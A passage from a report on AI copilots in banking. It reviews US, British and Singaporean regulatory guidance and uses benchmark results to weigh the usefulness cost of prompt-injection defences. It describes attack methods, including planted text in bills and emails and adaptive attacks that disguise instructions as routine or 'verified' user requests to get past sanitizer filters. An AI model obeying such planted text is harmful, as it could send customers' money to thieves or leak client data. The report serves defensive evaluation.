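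The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, so the exclusion matters less. The OCC says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The agencies also promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", but do not appear to have done so. The FDIC has issued a separate request, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology in general, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. It includes a question about how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of new technology from well-controlled experiments.

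The exclusion can be read as giving banks room to adapt. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework and that banks must still govern it. The results for copilots support the first point. Models' resistance to planted text and the defences both improved a great deal within a year, so a standard that prescribed a particular detector in April could have been out of date by December.

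American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is less favourable about the exclusion, because it leaves bankers to resolve the hardest questions about agents on their own. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The increase probably started from very few cases, but the insurance gaps matter to a bank whose agent sends money to a thief.

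The second reading fits the experience of banks that already ran agents. By October, examiners were questioning them about agents anyway. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that the three agencies asked how banks limit, monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can audit agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. The agencies declined to comment. Having those questions in the spring would have helped a bank that was then building an agent without a proper log.

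Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners to use when assessing generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", but it covers ordinary copilots. OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by the harm it could do and its freedom to act, rather than its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

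The framework illustrates this with four tiers, summarised in Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). They range from Tier 4, for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. A copilot that summarises public news would belong near Tier 4, and one that pays Marlow Print without human approval would be in or near Tier 1.

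Several of the framework's topics concern planted text directly:

- Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that it identifies prompt injection as a particular danger where agents hold sensitive information or can make transactions.
- It also warns that testing a system once may not be enough, since a new model version or a changed prompt can alter its behaviour.
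- According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, and having procedures to suspend a system or reverse what it did.

The last of these requires more than a log, and it may not work for payments, so the bank has to stop a wrong payment before it goes out.

None of this is a new requirement, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The firm also calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI. A national bank now knows which subjects an examiner may raise, but not what standard its answers must meet. A bank supervised by the Federal Reserve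 or the FDIC can use the framework as guidance, but its own examiners may apply different criteria.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it doesn't plan to write extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that holds named senior managers responsible for their areas. The false identity check at bunq would raise questions under the Consumer Duty if it happened at a British bank, because the bank's own assistant would have misled customers. In January 2026 a committee of MPs urged the FCA to publish practical guidance on AI by the end of the year. The Bank of England has been pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious AI-related disruption, according to Khaleej Times.

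In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines specifically for AI, covering generative AI and agents as well as older models. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much harm each could do, and match their testing, human oversight and monitoring to the result. MAS guidelines are not binding, unlike its notices, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's risk. A bank in Singapore would therefore have to include its copilot in the inventory or be ready to explain the omission to MAS.

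## What the controls cost in usefulness

An examiner may ask how a bank limits its copilot, but the bank also has to decide how much usefulness each limit is worth. The controls impose four kinds of cost:

| Cost | Controls that cause most of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that fail | Fixed plans, origin checks, limits on tools | The copilot refuses to pay a new supplier's first invoice |
| Harmless items blocked | Detectors, data loss rules, link filters | The copilot never sees a client's email because it contains a request |
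| Added time and computing | Checks that call a language model again | An answer takes 38 seconds instead of 17 |
| Staff work | Human approval, call-backs, alarms, labelling | A colleague phones Marlow Print about a new account number |

These costs overlap, so a firm can easily count the same loss twice. In AgentDojo's original tests, adding a detector cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when not under attack from 69.0% to 41.5%. *The Price of Safety* (2026) attributes the drop to false positives, so the harmless texts the detector blocked and the tasks it caused to fail were largely the same loss.

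A firm can have a person review each payment that an origin check blocks, so the task takes a few minutes of staff time instead of failing.

### Two firewalls tested on banking tasks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested whether a simple defence could keep a copilot both safe and useful. They put two filters, which they call firewalls, between the copilot and its tools. Each is a language model with a short set of instructions:

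- The Minimizer reads the inputs of each tool call and removes information that the user's task doesn't need.
- The Sanitizer reads each tool's result and rewrites it without any planted instructions before the copilot sees it.

These are the results for AgentDojo's banking suite, with GPT-4o as the copilot's model:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
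|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 78.2% | 37.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.7% | 34.5% | 4.9% |
| Spotlighting | 81.3% | 82.2% | 22.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 89.6% | 81.0% | 24.1% |
| Minimizer | 79.2% | 72.7% | 22.5% |
| Sanitizer | 77.1% | 79.4% | 0.0% |
| Both firewalls | 62.5% | 70.8% | 0.0% |

The detector stopped most attacks, but the copilot completed fewer than half of its tasks. Spotlighting had the highest utility under attack, yet more than a fifth of the attacks succeeded. The Sanitizer stopped every attack and left utility under attack about the same, but it lowered utility without attacks by almost 15 points. Utility without attacks matters more to a bank, because nearly all of its tasks involve no attack. The suite has only 16 tasks, so each task is worth 6.25 points and small differences between defences mean little.

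Bhagwatkar's team reports that the Sanitizer had no false positives, but they also found nine tasks, across all four suites, that failed more often with it than without it. They attribute seven to the copilot's own mistakes and two to the removal of necessary content. All nine would make the copilot less useful to a bank, whatever the cause, so a false-positive rate of zero doesn't show that a filter preserves usefulness.

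The Minimizer also replaced correct parameters with wrong ones. In one travel task, the copilot tried to look up the prices of four hotels it had found, and the Minimizer swapped them for four famous hotels that were not on the list, including the Ritz in Paris. If it did the same to an account number, the money could go to a stranger even without an attack. A payments team should therefore not let a language model rewrite sensitive parameters.

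### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that AgentDojo understates how useful a copilot remains under attack, for two reasons.

Some of the attacks overwrite information that the task needs. For example, when a user asks the copilot to pay a bill from December, the planted text replaces the amount and payment details in the bill. No copilot could then pay the bill, even if it resisted the attack.

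Some of AgentDojo's checks are also too rigid. One task is to send Alice a summary of an article, and the check requires exactly one new message in her inbox. If a planted link also reaches her, the task counts as failed even if the summary arrived. AgentDojo uses this check to penalise side effects, but the attack success rate already covers the link, so the check mixes security into the measure of usefulness.

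After the team corrected these faults, the undefended copilot completed 72.2% of attacked tasks across the four suites, up from 60.9%. In banking, its completion rate rose from 78.2% to 86.6%. The Sanitizer had appeared to make an attacked copilot slightly more useful on the original benchmark, but on the corrected one the copilot completed 81.5% of banking tasks with it, about five percentage points less than without it.

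Two other test suites have worse problems. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tool to the ones the copilot has chosen, then counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the copilot could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9%. The suite also measures usefulness by whether the copilot called the expected tools, and Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step. InjecAgent doesn't measure usefulness. A bank that receives a vendor's test results should therefore ask which benchmark and version produced them.

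### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A benchmark's fixed attacks give an average, but an adaptive attacker needs only the best text he can find:

fixed-attack result = average success over the benchmark's texts

adaptive-attack result ≈ highest success over all the texts the attacker can try

Bhagwatkar's team showed the difference by attacking their own Sanitizer in AgentDojo's Slack suite. They began with a standard attack. Where it failed, they disguised the planted text as routine information. Where that also failed, they had a language model rewrite the text up to ten times using feedback from the defence.

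| Attack | Added successes, Sanitizer | Added successes, PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Disguised as routine information | 12.5% | 64.0% |
| Rewritten with feedback | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| Total | 30.0% | 75.5% |

Like the Sanitizer, PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete planted instructions. In one successful attack, the Sanitizer deleted an obvious decoy but kept a passage that merely claimed to be a verified request from the user. The Sanitizer paper's claim that its firewalls achieve "perfect security" therefore holds only for the benchmarks' fixed attacks. ROPE's origin check ignores what a passage says about its own source.

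Classifiers are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found that these attacks raised the attack success rate from zero to 26.7% for the classifier PIGuard, and from 7.6% to 16.0% for Protect AI's. A bank that accepts many failed tasks in order to use a detector may get much less security than tests with fixed attacks would lead it to expect.

### When the test tasks differ from a bank's

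How much a control reduces usefulness depends heavily on the tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed on two benchmarks when it was not under attack. The AgentDojo figures come from Bhagwatkar's team, which took those for MELON and CaMeL from earlier publications, and the AgentDyn figures come from Ma's team.

| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 53.3% |
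| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 63.3% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 55.0% |
| Tool Filter | 73.1% | 8.3% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 11.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The difference is clearest with Tool Filter, because the model has to choose its tools before it reads anything. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on older benchmarks perform poorly on the team's own benchmark.

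A bank's own mix of tasks will match neither benchmark. It can estimate its loss by weighting each type of task:

share of tasks lost = sum over task types of (share of all tasks × share of that type lost)

Suppose a control spoils 2% of questions about internal files and 40% of tasks that use a value from an outside document (both figures are invented). If 90% of the bank's tasks are questions about internal files and the rest use outside values, the control spoils 5.8% of all tasks. If the two types are equally common, it spoils 21%.

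To measure how much a control would reduce the copilot's usefulness, the bank can first run the control in simulation, as it can with data loss prevention rules. The simulation somewhat overstates the loss, because a copilot that is actually blocked can sometimes finish the task another way.

### Results on newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a test of the two firewalls on a leading 2026 model. Newer models need less protection only in some cases. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, reports attack success rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.4, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview.

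Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the more resistant models in that test, with an attack success rate of 8.4%. Even so, it completed only 52.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% without an attack. Successful attacks can't account for most of that drop, so planted text can evidently stop a model from completing its task even when the attack fails. A defence that removes such text cleanly could recover some of the lost usefulness.

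Evidence is mixed on whether controls reduce usefulness less in more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness from multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable. In *AutoDojo*, however, DRIFT lowered task completion without an attack by 18 points for GPT-4o-mini and by about 25 points for the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, from 70.2% to 45.6%. A bank can't assume that upgrading the model will reduce the usefulness lost to its existing controls.

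### Time and computing

Classifiers add little delay. *AttriGuard* (2026) timed several defences on AgentDojo and found that copilots with a classifier were about as fast as undefended ones, and sometimes faster. Defences that call a language model again to clean or verify text were noticeably slower. CaMeL and IPIGuard were slowest, taking ten to a hundred times as long as the undefended copilot.

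Bhagwatkar's measurements are more favorable to CaMeL. On the banking and Slack suites without attacks, CaMeL took 839 seconds and the Sanitizer took 700. However, the Sanitizer itself more than tripled GPT-4o's time on the whole of AgentDojo without attacks, from 511 seconds to 1,697. It raised Qwen3-32B's time by only about 70%. Delays therefore depend heavily on the model and the test set-up, and a bank should measure its own.

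The Sanitizer is slow because it writes out every tool result again, one token at a time. The average output per task rose from 303 tokens to 1,675. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a study of general safety defences, likewise found that delay and energy use grew in proportion to the number of output tokens.

The extra computing usually adds little to the cost of an office copilot. At a hypothetical price of €10 per million output tokens, the Sanitizer's extra output would cost about €14 a day for 1,000 tasks. Waiting costs more. AgentSentry added 21 seconds to each task, which would mean almost six hours of waiting a day at that volume. At a hypothetical €40 an hour, that is about €230 a day if the analysts do nothing else while they wait.

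The cost of computing matters more in a customer app that handles millions of requests, where a bank may prefer a small, cheap model. *CapLite* (2026) compares defences on 15 models for this kind of use. The paper's own system, which doesn't rely on the model to write a plan or policy, allowed none of the attacks, while CaMeL allowed 20 of 13,935. Both completed the same share of tasks, but CaMeL's token cost was 5.5 times as high.

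| Defence | Tasks completed under attack, compared with CapLite | Successful attacks | Token cost, compared with CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 5.9 points more | 214 | 1.6 times |
| IPIGuard | 6.7 points more | 435 | 3.5 times |
| Progent | 11.6 points more | 676 | 3.7 times |

Spending more on computing did not improve security in this comparison. CapLite's designers chose the comparison, so it needs independent replication, but the table shows why a bank should look at all three columns together.

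### A break-even calculation

A bank can compare the cost of failed tasks with the losses that a control prevents. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 10 fewer clean tasks in every 100 with ROPE, and the attack success rate fell by 49.3 percentage points. In a hypothetical example using these results, the copilot handles 1,000 tasks a day, each failed task costs €15 because an employee has to do it by hand, and each successful attack costs €50,000.

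daily cost = 1,000 × 10% × €15 = €1,500

saving per attempted attack = 49.3% × €50,000 = €24,650

break-even interval = €24,650 ÷ €1,500 per day ≈ 16 days

ROPE is therefore worth using if attempts come more often than about once every 16 days. An attempt here means planted text that a copilot reads during a task the text could hijack, so an email that no copilot retrieves doesn't count.

The result is similar for the other three models that Ma's team tested:

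| Model | Daily cost | Saving per attempt | Break-even interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | €1,500 | €24,650 | 16 days |
| GPT-4o | €1,245 | €18,550 | 15 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | €2,250 | €25,250 | 11 days |
| Qwen3-235B | €3,000 | €30,800 | 10 days |

Other assumptions matter more than the choice among these models. If only 12.6% of attacks succeeded against the undefended copilot, as with GPT-5.4 in *INFUSE*, and it still completed 10 fewer tasks in every 100 with ROPE, the saving would fall to €6,150 per attempt. Attempts would then have to occur about every four days for ROPE to pay for itself. Other controls would also reduce the saving. If call-backs already caught 80% of the false payments that ROPE would stop, attempts against GPT-4o-mini would have to occur about every three days, instead of every 16, for ROPE to pay for itself.

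The same method shows when a control is too strict. Compared with the full system, ROPE's default rules without the router complete 11.7 fewer tasks per 100, which costs €1,755 a day, and save €150 per attempt (0.3% × €50,000). They would save more than they cost only if the bank faced more than about 12 attempts a day.

These figures are averages. A small firm that could not survive one large theft has reason to use more protection than the averages justify.

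### The same calculation for a read-only summariser

ROPE checks only state-changing tools, so in a copilot that only summarises, it would cause almost no tasks to fail but would also provide no protection.

The bank has to do the calculation for a control that does apply, such as a detector. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the copilot writes 1,000 summaries a day and the detector spoils 10% of them. Each spoiled summary costs only €5, since the analyst can read the document herself, so the daily cost is €500. The detector lowers the attack success rate by 30 percentage points.

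| What the summariser reads | Average damage from a successful attack | Saving per attempt | The detector pays if attempts come more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public news | €1,000 | €300 | Five every three days |
| Deal files and outside email | €1,000,000 | €300,000 | Once every 600 days |

For public news, the bank would probably do better to show the sources and accept an occasional bad summary. For deal files, preventing leaks easily justifies the summaries the detector spoils, although a link filter might prevent many of the same leaks and spoil far fewer summaries.

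### Evidence from financial firms

There is little field evidence on how much these controls reduce copilots' usefulness. No financial firm seems to have published how many copilot features it switched off for security reasons, or how much work its staff lost as a result. The closest figures are about unapproved AI tools, and they come from vendors with a commercial interest in the results.

ChannelNews' *L’IA générative multiplie les risques de fuites de données* reports data from financial firms that use the security company Netskope. In the year to February 2026, the share of users with personal AI apps fell from 76% to 36%, while the share using tools managed by their employer rose from 33% to 79%. Many of the firms also blocked apps that didn't meet their security requirements. Staff may have moved to approved tools because they were given them, but the data doesn't show whether strict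 controls on those tools drove anyone back to personal ones.

Surveys outside finance suggest that employees could turn to unapproved AI tools if controls make the approved ones less useful. According to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026), nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI tools even if their employer banned the tools and might discipline them. Respondents used unapproved tools because the approved ones didn't meet their needs or their employer offered nothing suitable. Managers may not set a good example, since 65% of decision-makers used unapproved tools, compared with 31% of other employees.

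Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* describes a November 2025 survey of 2,000 people in Britain and the United States. In it, 60% agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines, and 23% had shared financial statements or sales data with such tools. Survey answers may not match what people do at a bank that monitors their computers, but these suggest that controls that slow work down could lead staff to use unapproved tools, a risk the break-even calculation leaves out.

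If an analyst takes a failed task to a personal chatbot, the bank's controls no longer protect the client's data. If five of the 100 tasks that fail each day end up there, and each causes an average of €200 in expected harm (an invented figure), the control's daily cost rises from €1,500 to €2,500, and the break-even interval for GPT-4o-mini falls from 16 days to 10. A bank can check for this by comparing the times when its copilot refuses a task with the times when staff open outside AI sites.
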